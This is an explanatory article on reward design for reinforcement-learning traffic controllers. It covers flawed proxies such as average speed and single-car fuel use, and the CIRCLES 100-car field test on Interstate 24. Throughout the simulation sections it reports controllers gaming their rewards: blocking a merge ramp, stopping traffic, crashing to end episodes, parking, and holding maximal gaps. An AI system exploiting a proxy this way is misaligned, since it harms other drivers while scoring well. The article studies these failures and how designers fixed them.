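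The main road carries 2,000 cars per hour, or 0.56 per second. Each saves 6.7 seconds if nobody merges, so blocking the ramp saves 3.7 seconds of travel time for every second it lasts. A single driver stopped on the ramp loses only one second in that time. If nobody is queuing behind that driver, total travel time is lower if the ramp stays blocked forever. So even a reward for short commutes could leave one person stranded if the main road is busy enough.

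The stopped car delays the drivers behind it, which changes the result. At 200 cars per hour, one more joins the queue every 18 seconds. After t seconds, about t/18 drivers are waiting and together they have lost about t²/36 seconds, while drivers on the main road have gained 3.7t seconds. The losses overtake the gains after about 133 seconds and then grow quickly.

A queue also lowers average speed, if the average includes the waiting cars. With 20 cars moving at 30 m/s and four standing still, the mean is 600 / 24 = 25 m/s, the same as merging would give. In this example, blocking the ramp gives a higher average than merging only while moving cars outnumber stopped ones by more than five to one. A long ramp full of stationary cars would make blocking score lower than merging even under the faulty reward, but a short ramp has room for only a few cars.

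### Four faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested four traffic proxies, one of which replaced commute time with speed. The four proxies cover the three kinds of error described earlier: misweighting, ontological error and errors of scope.

| Proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too light a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
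| Too light a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

Two of these proxies set a penalty too low, but only one of them failed. A reward is dangerous when some available behaviour scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective, and a designer can't tell that from the kind of error alone. A light penalty on acceleration may be fairly safe because smooth driving also tends to keep traffic moving, which gives the controller another reason to drive smoothly. But changing lanes can help one car get ahead while the cars around it have to brake, and then only the penalty discourages it.

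A scope error occurs when the designer rewards speed on only part of the road. If only speed near the merge counts, the controller can hold cars back before that stretch without lowering the reward, and the few that reach it can drive fast. Speed may be a good measure in such a case, but the designer has ignored the rest of the road. Vinitsky tried to prevent a similar problem on Interstate 210 by hiding the controller's position from it.

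These distinctions matter mainly because each error needs a different fix. A designer can correct a misweighting by changing a coefficient, and a scope error by measuring more of the road. An ontological error requires a new measurement, because no coefficient can turn average speed into commute time.

### Larger networks and finer control

The true reward stayed fairly good as the networks grew to a certain size, then dropped sharply when the policy switched from merging to stopping. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition, a term from physics for abrupt changes like the freezing of water.

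One plausible explanation is that behaviour between merging and stopping earns a lower reward than either. Suppose the ramp car hesitates and then merges at 15 m/s, slowing the 20 other cars to 20 m/s. The mean speed is then 19.8 m/s, well below both the 25 m/s of a clean merge and the 28.6 m/s of a blocked ramp. Training that improves a policy in small steps would have to pass through this worse behaviour to get from merging to stopping. A small network may never get past it, but a larger one may, and its behaviour then changes completely.

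This makes testing harder. A team that tried the reward on a small neural network would see sensible merging and could reasonably conclude that the reward was sound. But good behaviour from a network as tiny as the ring-road policy of Wu and colleagues is weak evidence of how a much larger one will behave with the same reward. A trend line through the results of several small networks wouldn't help either, because there is no gradual decline before the drop. Partly for this reason, Pan and colleagues proposed detectors for abnormal policies, which a later section covers.

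Finer control had a similar effect. Pan and colleagues kept the network's size fixed and rounded each acceleration it chose to the nearest multiple of some step, so a smaller step gave more precise control. As the step shrank, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Someone watching only the proxy during training would not have noticed the problem. The added precision, which would normally improve a car, made the outcome worse because the reward was wrong.

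### Would a correlation check have caught it?

An obvious precaution is to check whether the proxy correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation only in the merge experiment where the proxy used speed in place of commute time. The check would have exposed the problem there, but the other proxies that did harm in training correlated positively with the true reward.

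Even for the merge, whether average speed looks like a good reward depends on whose driving the designer checks. *Correlated Proxies* finds a positive correlation between average speed and short commutes when the controlled cars imitate human drivers. Human drivers nearly always merge when they can, so the main thing that varies is congestion, which both lowers speed and lengthens commutes. The data contain hardly any cars that stop on a ramp indefinitely. A designer who looked at ordinary traffic would find good evidence for using average speed. That evidence would be correct for ordinary traffic but of little use for predicting behaviour that only appears after training.

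### Who loses when the ramp is blocked

The passengers in the stopped car lose the most because they never arrive, though in a real car one of them could probably take the wheel. The drivers stuck behind them can't do that, and they have no way of knowing that the car will stay stopped.

Each driver on the main road benefits only a little. In the invented example, each saves 6.7 seconds per kilometre and probably wouldn't notice.

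### Does the result hold outside this simulation?

There are good reasons to be cautious about generalizing from the blocked ramp. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose a flawed proxy to study what happens when a reward is wrong. The road is short, the simulated drivers never honk or call the police, and any operator of a real fleet would notice a car parked on a ramp.

Later papers that report the same behaviour reuse the same simulation, so they add less support than results from separate simulations would. In *Correlated Proxies*, for example, the speed-trained policy's true reward was about 25 times worse than that of human-like driving, but the researchers had tuned the training partly to ensure that reward hacking occurred. The experiment shows that this failure is possible, but provides very little evidence about how often designers should expect it.

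However, average speed was already a standard measure. Wu and colleagues had used it as a reward on several layouts, and the 2018 Flow benchmarks used it to score controllers. Before Pan and colleagues published their experiment, Cui and colleagues had found that it could be manipulated while they were trying to build better traffic controllers.

Cui and colleagues simulated a merge with 600 metres of single-lane highway before the junction, a 200-metre ramp and 100 metres of road after the junction. Controlled vehicles made up 10% of the main-road traffic, and people drove all the cars on the ramp. One network controlled up to five vehicles at a time. For each reward, they trained three policies, kept the one with the highest return and tested it in 100 simulations of about 17 minutes each.

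| Reward used in training | Average speed | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 7.3 m/s | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Average speed | 19.3 m/s | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| 2018 benchmark reward | 19.0 m/s | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Outflow | 16.2 m/s | 1,865 | 1,804 |

The policy trained on average speed made traffic more than two and a half times as fast as human driving, but 11% fewer cars got through. A controlled car can achieve this by slowing down just after it enters, which keeps other cars off the road until those ahead have room to accelerate. Average speed fails as a measure because the controller can influence which cars are counted. Cui and colleagues point out that average speed, outflow and average delay would all rank policies in the same order if the controller could not affect how many cars entered.

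As in the blocked-ramp simulation, the policy earns more reward by keeping some drivers from joining the traffic, which raises the average speed. Here, though, the controlled cars are on the main road, and the drivers they shut out are mostly behind them on the highway. Together, the two simulations are stronger evidence against rewarding average speed on open roads than either is alone.

Average speed can also make a failed controller look excellent. Cui and colleagues trained one on a single-lane model of Interstate 696 in Michigan, with up to 30 controlled vehicles and outflow as the reward. Training went badly, and only 367 cars per hour left the road, compared with 937 under human driving. Of all the controllers they tested on that road, this one let the fewest cars through but had the highest average speed, 19.6 m/s.

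In another experiment, each controlled car made its own decisions and received the average speed of all vehicles as its reward for as long as it stayed on the road. One car stopped on the main road, holding up the traffic behind it, and let the merging cars drive past at full speed. Outflow fell to 271 cars per hour, about 17% of the human baseline, and average speed fell to 1.5 m/s.

The sum of rewards explains why a policy trained on speed produced such low speeds. Ignoring discounting and a constant factor, a car that crosses the 700 metres at an average speed v collects v for 700 / v seconds, which totals 700 at any speed. A car that stays for the whole 1,000 seconds at an average of 1.54 m/s collects 1,540, so it earns more than twice as much by blocking the road as by driving through. Cui and colleagues describe the policy as stuck in a local optimum, meaning that small changes don't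 improve it, although a very different policy would be better for traffic. A bonus of 20 for leaving the road brought outflow back to 1,745 cars per hour. Instead replacing the speed reward with a fixed penalty for every time step a car spent on the road brought outflow to 1,750.

### Small differences in the formula

The 2018 benchmark reward is also based on speed, but in the tests on the short merge it increased outflow as well. It compares each vehicle's speed with a desired speed and squares the shortfalls before adding them up. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, the invented example gives:

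| | Sum of shortfalls | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 21 × 5 = 105 | 21 × 5² = 525 |
| Ramp car stops | 30 | 30² = 900 |

A smaller sum means a higher reward. The plain sum, which is equivalent to average speed, favours stopping the ramp car. The squared sum favours merging, because one very large shortfall counts for more than many small ones. This may partly explain why the benchmark reward did better, but that reward also penalises controlled cars for leaving small gaps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Even with the squared sum, if merging slowed more than 36 cars by 5 m/s each, their squared shortfalls would exceed 900 and stopping the ramp car would again earn the higher reward.

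Cui and colleagues recommend rewarding outflow, the rate at which cars leave the road, instead of average speed, because keeping cars off the road eventually reduces outflow. This solves the problem they found, but it might not prevent a controller from blocking a ramp. Without any merging, their main road could deliver close to 2,000 cars per hour, more than the 1,804 that their best policy achieved with merging. A controller able to close the ramp could earn a higher reward by doing so. Their controller could not do this because it controlled no cars on the ramp.

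## How was a reward built for 100 cars on a real highway?

All the failures described so far happened in simulation. CIRCLES, a university-led research consortium that worked with General Motors, Nissan and Toyota, needed a reward for a controller that would drive among real commuters. It estimated that smoother traffic could cut energy use by at least 10%, and in November 2022 it put 100 controlled cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) lists five versions of the controller, with the reward for each and what the controller learned from it.

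The team simulated a single lane rather than a copy of the highway. The front car replays speeds that an instrumented car recorded on Interstate 24, including many stop-and-go waves. The controlled car drives behind it, usually followed by 24 IDM drivers, so one car in 25 is controlled, a penetration rate of 4%.

This set-up rules out some of the tricks in the merge simulations. The front car follows its recording whatever happens behind it, and no cars enter or leave, so the controller can't raise the average speed by keeping others off the road. But because the road has no ramps or second lane, the reward also can't include delays to merging drivers. The team fitted a model of lane changes to data from the highway, but used it only for testing.

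The true objective was the fuel economy of all the cars together, measured as total miles driven divided by total gallons burnt. As in the Interstate 210 simulation, the team instead penalized the controller for fuel use at every step. Vinitsky and others on the project note that the two goals are equivalent if every run covers the same stretch of road. But their training runs lasted a fixed time, so a car could also burn less fuel by covering less road.

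### Versions 1 and 2: one car's own fuel

The reward for version 1 had two terms:

reward = −c₀ × E − c₁ × a²

E is the rate at which the controlled car burns fuel, a is its acceleration, and c₀ and c₁ are weights the designers choose. Squaring the acceleration penalizes one hard brake more than several gentle ones.

Both terms are penalties, so every further second of driving lowers the total. If the penalty is about 1 per step, a full run of 1,000 steps scores −1,000, while a run that ends in a crash after 50 steps scores −50, so the simulated cars learned to crash. They also opened very large gaps, which saved fuel and incurred no penalty.

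Version 2 added a constant and a gap penalty:

reward = 1 − c₀ × E − c₁ × a² − c₂ × P

The car receives the constant as a reward for each step it keeps going. This makes a difference only because a crash cuts the run short. If all runs were equally long, every policy would collect the same amount from the constant. P is 1 when the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise.

Vinitsky and others used a reward of this form for an earlier controller, which they tried on four Toyotas in 2021. Their weights were 1 for fuel in gallons per hour, 0.002 for squared acceleration and 2 for the gap penalty. The penalty applied when the gap was above 120 metres, below 7 metres or below one second of following time. They call it essential because a car uses the least energy by coming to a full stop.

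To see why, suppose a hypothetical car burns one gallon an hour at a steady 30 mph (30 miles per gallon) and 0.3 gallons an hour while idling.

| What the controlled car does | Fuel term | Gap term | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 30 mph with a normal gap | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still, car ahead less than 120 m away | −0.3 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Stands still, car ahead more than 120 m away | −0.3 | −2 | −1.3 |

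Without the gap term, a parked car would always earn more reward than a moving one, even though it gets zero miles per gallon. The gap term ends this advantage once the car ahead is 120 metres away.

The constant of 1 may also be too small. At 60 mph and 30 miles per gallon, the car burns two gallons an hour and earns −1 per step even if it drives perfectly, so a crash could still raise its total reward. Jang and colleagues report that version 2 kept crashing and opening large gaps. Most version 2 controllers made fuel economy worse. Some saved fuel for the controlled car, but not for the traffic as a whole.

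This last result matters most for other drivers because the reward counted one car's fuel, and a car can save fuel in ways that don't help the cars behind it, such as braking late.

The outcome also depended on the designers' judgement, because the formula left out part of what they wanted. Vinitsky and others chose the formula's weights through an informal search, keeping those that saved fuel and also produced driving that looked reasonable to them. In simulation, the resulting four-car controller cut its own fuel use by 16% and that of the cars in its platoon by 10% on average.

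### Rules that override the policy

The four-car controller also showed that a gap penalty may not be enough. The penalty taught the car to stay within 120 metres of the car ahead, so larger gaps rarely occurred late in training, and the network gradually lost any sensible behaviour it had learned for them. When the gap exceeded about 150 metres at high speed, the car slowly braked, which widened the gap further.

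Such gaps occur on a real highway when several cars ahead change lanes in quick succession, or when the radar loses the car ahead on a sharp curve and returns a distance of 250 metres. Vinitsky and others therefore blended a fixed acceleration of 0.75 m/s² into the command as the gap grew. It made up half of the command at 120 metres and 95% at 150 metres.

In later controllers that set the car's acceleration, the team built two such rules into the training itself. A gap-closing rule makes the car accelerate at 1.5 m/s² when the gap reaches an upper limit, and a failsafe makes it brake at 3 m/s² when the gap reaches a lower limit:

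upper limit = the larger of 120 m and 6 s × v

lower limit = 6 s × (v × (1 + 4/30) + 1 − speed of the car ahead)

Here v is the controlled car's speed in m/s. Between the limits, the policy chooses the acceleration.

Jang and colleagues describe the upper limit as 120 metres or six seconds, but their formula uses the larger distance. At 10 m/s the car may fall 120 metres behind, which is 12 seconds of driving. At 30 m/s it may fall 180 metres behind.

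The lower limit is the distance at which the car would hit the one ahead within six seconds, calculated as if the controlled car were going somewhat faster than it is. This gives a limit of 30 metres when both cars drive at 30 m/s and 14 metres when both drive at 10 m/s. If the calculation used the actual speeds, the failsafe would allow a gap of one metre between two cars driving at 30 m/s, because their closing speed is zero. Simulated human drivers mostly kept a gap close to the lower limit, so nearly all the room above it was available for absorbing waves.

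The upper limit prevents a car from staying parked, because it has to set off again once the car ahead is 120 metres away. It also limits how much fuel the car can save by driving a shorter distance.

In simulation, a policy trained with such rules could leave all the braking to the failsafe, as Vinitsky's controller on Interstate 210 did. A real car's own safety systems may act at different distances than the simulated rule does, so a policy that relied on the rule could behave differently on the road.

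The team therefore penalized the controller for every step in which a rule overrode it. The acceleration penalty applies to the car's actual acceleration after an override, so the failsafe's hard braking also lowers the controller's reward.

### Versions 3 and 4: the cars behind

Version 3 charged the controller for everybody's fuel:

reward = 1 − c₀ × (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₂₅) − c₁ × a² − c₂ × P

E₁ is the controlled car's fuel rate and E₂ to E₂₅ are those of the 24 drivers behind it. P is now 1 whenever a rule overrides the policy.

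The team also made the training runs longer. The simulated drivers follow about 1.24 seconds apart, so a change in the controlled car's speed takes roughly half a minute to reach the last of them. If a run ends sooner, the reward includes the loss from opening a gap but not the full benefit to the drivers at the back.

The crashes and stopping disappeared. Fuel economy rose by 20% for the whole platoon and by 27% for the controlled car. The controlled car gained more than the others, even though its fuel use was only one of 25 equal parts of the fuel term, because it saved fuel by not braking for waves.

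But the car now stayed at the largest gap the rules allowed. The override penalty is zero just below the limit and applies in full at the limit, so it penalizes a gap of 119 metres no more than one of 30. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) found that a larger maximum gap saves more fuel but usually lowers throughput.

Some of the incentive may come from the fixed length of the runs. Lichtlé and colleagues trained on 50-second runs, in which a front car at 10 m/s covers 500 metres. A controlled car that starts 20 metres behind it and ends 120 metres behind covers only 400 metres, so it burns less fuel even if its fuel economy is no better.

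As on the ring road, the single simulated lane hid the main drawback of such gaps, which is that other drivers cut into them.

Version 4 added a small cost for each metre of gap:

reward = 1 − c₀ × (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₂₅) − c₁ × a² − c₂ × P − c₃ × gap

This penalty rises gradually, so the controller earns more reward by closing a gap it isn't using. Jang and colleagues call the resulting gaps reasonable. Fuel economy rose by 27% for the controlled car, the same as with version 3, and by 23% for the platoon, 3 points more than with version 3. The gap penalty may not have caused the platoon's extra gain, because version 4 also gave the controller a target speed based on traffic further ahead.

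Lichtlé and colleagues publish the weights for a controller close to version 4:

reward = −0.06 × mean fuel rate − 0.02 × a² − 0.6 × P − 0.005 × gap / v

The following time, in seconds, is the gap divided by the speed. The last term applies only when the gap is above 10 metres and the speed is above 1 m/s, because dividing by a speed near zero would produce a very large penalty in a standing queue.

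At 10 m/s, the penalty per step is 0.015 for a gap of 30 metres and 0.05 for a gap of 100 metres. The difference of 0.035 is about the same as the penalty for braking at 1.3 m/s². The penalty for an override is 0.6, twelve times that for the 100-metre gap. Keeping a large gap for a while can therefore be worthwhile if it prevents some braking, but the controller should avoid the limits almost entirely.

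Lichtlé and colleagues tested this controller on six recordings that they had not used in training, with 200 vehicles behind the front car. The table shows the gain in fuel economy for the calmest recording and for the one with the largest gain.

| Recording | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4%, with lane changes | 10%, no lane changes | 10%, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly free flow | +4.3% | +6.1% | +7.3% | +8.4% |
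| Many stop-and-go waves | +20.0% | +15.4% | +29.0% | +18.6% |

In heavy waves, lane changes reduced the benefit, presumably because drivers moved into the gaps before the controlled cars could use them. But they helped throughput, since other drivers filled the gaps. With 4% of cars controlled and lane changes allowed, throughput on the second recording fell by 5%.

### A fuel model without gear shifts

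All these rewards depend on a formula for fuel use, and a car can learn the wrong behaviour even from an accurate one. A real car's fuel rate changes abruptly when the gearbox changes gear. The engine turns faster and burns more fuel just below the speed at which the gearbox shifts up than just above it.

Suppose a car burns 1.0 gallon an hour at 40 mph, 1.2 at 44 mph just before it shifts up, and 1.15 at 48 mph in the higher gear. An hour at a steady 44 mph takes 1.2 gallons. Driving half an hour at 40 mph and half an hour at 48 mph covers the same 44 miles on 1.075 gallons, ignoring the fuel used to change speed. A controller trained on this car would learn to alternate between the two speeds.

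That would create waves in the traffic behind it. The saving would also apply to only one gearbox, so the drivers behind, whose cars shift at other speeds, would get the waves but not the saving.

*Reducing Detailed Vehicle Energy Dynamics to Physics-Like Models* (Khoudari, Almatrudi and colleagues, 2023) solves this by replacing the detailed vehicle models with simpler ones. The CIRCLES team trained on models of this kind, which are smooth polynomials that give the fuel rate from speed, acceleration and road slope and average out the jumps.

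Two properties of the polynomials matter for the reward because together they make constant speed the most fuel-efficient way to drive, under reasonable constraints. At a fixed speed, fuel use is a convex function of acceleration (its graph curves upwards), so alternating between speeding up and slowing down never burns less fuel than holding a steady speed. At a fixed acceleration, fuel per mile is a convex function of speed, apart from a small exception where the engine cuts its fuel supply, so varying the speed over a stretch of road doesn't save fuel either.

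The simplified model describes any single car less accurately, but it makes a better reward because it represents an average car of its class. It still has to be roughly right, or the controller will reduce the modeled fuel use without saving real fuel. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data from Chassis Dynamometer Experiments* (Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues, 2025) later compared such models with measurements from real cars on rollers.

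### Version 5: ordinary cruise control

Versions 1 to 4 all set the car's acceleration directly, which the team could do on only a few vehicles. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this kind of control has to ignore the car's own acceleration commands, including those from its safety systems, so the team had to supply its own safety layer. Carmakers also restrict access to their sensors, and on most of the fleet the researchers could not read the radar's measurement of the distance to the car ahead.

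Version 5 instead changed the settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down for the car ahead. The policy picked a maximum speed and one of three following distances (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds), just as a driver can with buttons on the steering wheel. This gave the policy less precise control, but it kept the carmaker's safety features working and allowed the team to equip nearly 100 cars, most of them Nissan Rogues.

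The policy no longer knew the size of the gap, only whether there was a car within about 80 metres. The reward could still use the gap and the fuel of the drivers behind, because the simulator knows both:

reward = 1 − c₀ × mean fuel rate − c₁ × a² − c₂ × P − c₄ × (v − target speed)²

The new last term penalises the car for driving faster or slower than a target speed, which a central server calculates for each part of the highway. The reward no longer includes a separate penalty for each metre of gap. The target-speed term probably discourages large gaps to some extent, since a car has to drive more slowly than the traffic ahead to open one.

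With this term, good traffic was defined partly by the software on the server, which Lee and colleagues call the Speed Planner, rather than by the reward alone. They designed it to improve overall traffic flow and note that it could serve any other objective.

The planner used average speeds from INRIX, a commercial provider. These covered road segments about half a mile long, combined all lanes, and arrived about three minutes late. A wave that travels backwards at 15 km/h moves 750 metres in that time, nearly the length of a segment. The planner corrected for the delay and added live reports from the controlled cars, but Lichtlé and colleagues warn that driving exactly at its target speed would not guarantee smooth traffic or reasonable gaps. That is a good reason to make the target speed one of several terms in the reward. Their own controller also did fairly well without the target speed,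 with the gain in fuel economy falling only from 20.0% to 16.9% on the recording with the most waves.

Jang and colleagues further limited the speed setting after drivers commented on the ride during testing. The setting could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always had to be between 20 and 73 mph. Because of the 20 mph minimum, the policy could not stop the car, so the car stopped only when its cruise control stopped it for a vehicle ahead.

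### The simulation results and the 60 mph switch

Jang and colleagues trained a low-speed and a high-speed controller and compared them with simulated human driving, with 4% of vehicles controlled. They tested them in a bottleneck, a shockwave (a stop-and-go wave) and free-flowing traffic, using two versions of the Speed Planner. Each cell in the table below gives the results for both versions. "Combined" is the controller they deployed, which uses the low-speed controller below 60 mph and the high-speed one above.

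| Traffic and its speed under human driving | Controller | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, 11.6 mph | Low-speed | −6.7% / −8.2% | +14.7% / +14.3% | +8.7% / +8.1% |
| | Combined | −2.9% / −2.9% | +14.7% / +14.7% | +9.2% / +9.2% |
| Shockwave, 40.1 mph | Low-speed | −18.5% / −23.2% | +2.0% / +2.8% | −1.7% / −2.2% |
| | Combined | −17.5% / −23.0% | +1.7% / +2.7% | −2.1% / −2.3% |
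| Free flow, 71.9 mph | Low-speed | −25.1% / −29.5% | +2.4% / +1.4% | −27.5% / −34.3% |
| | Combined | 0.0% / +0.2% | +1.6% / +1.5% | +0.3% / +0.4% |

The low-speed controller's largest fuel saving came in free flow, where there were no waves to remove. The controller slowed traffic from 72 mph to 52 mph with one planner and 47 mph with the other. Cars burn less fuel per mile at 50 mph than at 70, mainly because air resistance rises steeply with speed, so the saving was real but didn't come from smoothing traffic.

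On a ten-mile trip, slowing from 72 to 52 mph adds about 3.2 minutes and saves about 0.07 gallons. At $3.50 a gallon, that is 24 cents, so each driver in the lane would save about $4.50 per hour of added travel time. A few drivers might accept that trade, but the controller would impose it on everyone behind a controlled car who couldn't change lanes.

This was the best result in the table by the project's stated measure, miles per gallon for all vehicles. The team noticed the problem because it also measured speed and throughput, which the reward did not directly include. The penalty for missing the target speed evidently did not prevent the slowdown.

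Most of the other candidates behaved similarly. Two other reinforcement learning controllers slowed free-flowing traffic by more than 20%, and the separate Microaccel family of controllers slowed it by 12–15%. A third reinforcement learning controller slowed it by only 0.9% but saved almost no fuel in those conditions. This suggests the slowdown comes more from the goal of saving fuel than from a quirk of one reward.

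The team left the reward unchanged and restricted the low-speed controller to speeds below 60 mph. Above that, the high-speed controller took over, which saved almost no fuel but kept up with traffic. In free flow, the combined controller's results match the high-speed controller's exactly, so the cars apparently never dropped below 60 mph there. If a car did slow to below 60 mph on a clear road, the low-speed controller would take over and might hold it back.

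The switch reduced the fuel saving in the bottleneck, where the combined controller saved less than half as much fuel as the low-speed controller. Its 15% gain in throughput there is limited evidence for the reward, because every candidate raised throughput by 9–15%, including the high-speed controller, which reduced fuel per mile by only 0.9%.

In their list of versions, Jang and colleagues credit version 5 with a 23% gain in fuel economy, close to the better of the two shockwave results. On another congested recording from Interstate 24, the deployed controller raised miles per gallon by 9.1%, just under the 10% that CIRCLES had hoped for. In the bottleneck it saved about 3%. These figures come from a small number of recorded drives, so the expected saving on an ordinary morning depends heavily on how many waves there are.

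## What did the highway test show for the drivers nearby?

Traffic was smoother close behind the controlled cars than further back, but the test gave no reliable estimate of how much fuel or time other drivers saved or lost. CIRCLES ran the test during the morning rush into Nashville from Monday 14 to Friday 18 November 2022. Ameli, Mcquade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*, call it the largest experiment to date in influencing traffic from moving vehicles.

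### Cars, drivers and cameras

The test cars' drivers included people recruited from local colleges, as well as security guards, delivery drivers and relatives of team members. Jang and colleagues report that 702 people answered the announcement, 308 passed the checks and 170 came to the training, enough to keep 100 cars on the road while some drivers took breaks. They did the steering, switched the controller on when they reached their assigned lane, and stayed in that lane. According to Lee and colleagues, 97 of the 100 cars ran the trained controller.

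The test added cars to the morning rush hour, whereas commuters using such a controller would be on the road anyway. Most of the driving took place between 6:30 and 9:30 am. About two thirds of the test cars circled in lanes 2 and 3, and the rest followed a partly overlapping route in lane 4. The team had considered a single loop for all of them, but expected the extra cars to cause a queue at one exit that might reach back onto the highway.

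Roadside poles held 276 cameras that recorded passing vehicles along 4.2 miles of the highway. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet drove 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours. At most 58 cars drove towards Nashville with the controller on at the same time. On Friday the fleet made up 2.0–2.7% of inbound traffic, or 2.7–3.6% in the three lanes it used, compared with the 4% assumed in the simulations. Even these figures seem to include fleet cars whose drivers had switched the controller off.

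The controller was meant to work only on the westbound side, towards Nashville. From Monday to Thursday, a few cars also tried out software for the following day. Jang and colleagues list these events:

| Day | Main fleet | Test cars | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars on ordinary cruise control | 5 with the trained controller | Delayed response to commands; missing or default target speeds; a speed setting of 59 mph at a full stop |
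| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 with the trained controller | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with the trained controller | 10 | Some eastbound positions read as westbound; Speed Planner server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80 cars with the trained controller | 10 | Speed Planner server slow or not responding |
| Friday | Full fleet with the trained controller | None | None listed |

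The controller was on 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers becoming more comfortable with it and to more reliable communication with the cars. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Thursday's server fault. Without a fresh target speed, a car lacked an input that its reward had trained it to follow. Wednesday, Thursday and Friday were therefore not repeats of the same experiment, and only Friday had the full fleet and no listed faults.

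### The missing comparison

To measure the controlled cars' effect, researchers need to know the counterfactual, which is how traffic would have moved on the same morning without them. A simulator can provide it by running the same arriving cars twice, once with the controller and once without. The ring-road experiment came close, because the same people drove on the same track a minute or two before the controller took over. On a highway, the drivers at 8 am are different people from those at 7 am, and weather, crashes and the number of commuters change from day to day.

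Jang and colleagues consider comparisons between days unreliable for this reason, but they still present a few, with Tuesday as the baseline. Tuesday's speeds formed two clusters, at around 10 m/s and 30 m/s. On Friday the clusters were less distinct, and speeds and accelerations together covered a smaller range. Smoother traffic should produce this pattern, but the bad weather that kept the fleet parked on Tuesday would also have changed how everyone else drove. The paper also contradicts itself about Friday's speeds, reporting a smaller variance than Tuesday's in the text but a higher standard deviation in the caption of Friday's histogram.

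A longer experiment could solve the problem by choosing at random, over many weeks, the days on which the controllers are active. Differences in weather and demand would then tend to average out. Switching the controllers on and off within a morning would give more comparisons per week, but a wave that travels at 15 km/h takes about 27 minutes to cover the 4.2 miles. Traffic would still be affected by the previous setting for nearly half an hour after each switch, so a two-hour rush would have few periods that reflect only one setting. Nice and colleagues acknowledge the short deployment as a limitation and suggest extending it to months or years.

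Lee and colleagues instead look at individual moments. On Wednesday at about 7 am, a traffic wave weakened as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four with inactive controllers did, and weakened again behind several active ones. The comparison is suggestive because it follows one wave on one morning, but it is only one example picked from a week of waves.

Their other example is weaker. At about 8:25 am on Wednesday, vehicles burned a lot of fuel on one stretch while every controller there was off, and Thursday's data had no comparable area of high fuel use. Much of that stretch is uphill, which raises fuel use, but can't explain the whole difference because the hill was there on both days. Drivers who were still getting used to the system may also have switched it off because the traffic was already bad. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the cars may have helped.

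### Comparing drivers by distance

Jang and colleagues needed a comparison group from the same mornings, so they used drivers further behind the controlled cars. They measured each vehicle's distance at every moment to the nearest car ahead with an active controller, and sorted the data into 50-metre bands. If the controlled cars absorb waves, the drivers just behind them should have a smoother ride than drivers further back.

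They pooled the data from 7 to 9 am on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, which gave more than 2.5 million data points per band. Close behind a controlled car, average speed was lower, speeds varied less, and estimated fuel use was lower and steadier.

Jang and colleagues also calculated how widely speeds and accelerations spread out in slower traffic. They took a sample from Friday between 7 and 8 am, kept the points below 23 m/s (51 mph), and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to speed v and acceleration a together. The measure of spread is the determinant of its covariance matrix:

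determinant = variance of v × variance of a − (covariance of v and a)²

The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This 29% difference exaggerates the difference in spread because the determinant multiplies two squared quantities. The area that the points cover in a plot of speed against acceleration grows with the square root of the determinant, so it is about 16% smaller for the nearer group. If speed and acceleration contributed equally to that reduction, the standard deviation of each would be only about 8% smaller.

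The direction of the result agrees with the ring-road experiment and the simulations, which makes some smoothing plausible. But the two numbers come from one hour on one day, without a margin of error. The pooled data doesn't remove this uncertainty, because its millions of points come from only three mornings, and vehicles caught in the same wave don't provide independent evidence.

### How congestion could produce the same pattern

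In the bands just behind controlled cars, a larger share of drivers are in jams than in the bands further back, even if the controller has no effect on anybody. This is because cars are closer together in a jam. Suppose one car in 40 in a lane is controlled. In a jam with 20 metres of road per car, the 39 drivers behind each controlled car stretch back about 800 metres. In fast traffic with 50 metres per car, they stretch back about two kilometres.

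To see what this does to the averages, suppose all traffic moves at one of the two speeds around which Tuesday's data clustered, and the share of drivers in jams falls from 70% near a controlled car to 60% further back:

| Position | Share at 10 m/s | Share at 30 m/s | Average speed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a controlled car | 70% | 30% | 16 m/s | 9.2 m/s |
| Further back | 60% | 40% | 18 m/s | 9.8 m/s |

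Both the average and the standard deviation rise with distance, as they did on the highway, although no controlled car has changed anyone's speed. The highway pattern alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that the controller worked. Because the shares are invented, the example doesn't show that congestion caused the highway pattern.

The determinants are less vulnerable to this because they leave out fast traffic. But speeds below 23 m/s still range from a standstill to about 50 mph, so the same sorting can happen within that range. Lane and time of day could also matter. If controlled cars were closer together in one lane or during one half-hour, the short distances would contain more data from that lane or half-hour.

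Researchers could check this by repeating the analysis with the fleet's data from Monday, when most of the cars used ordinary cruise control, and Wednesday, when the controllers were off for most of the time. If speed and fuel use also rose with distance behind those cars, the trained controller would not be the explanation. Jang and colleagues do not report such a test. They describe their findings as preliminary and say that further analysis may change them.

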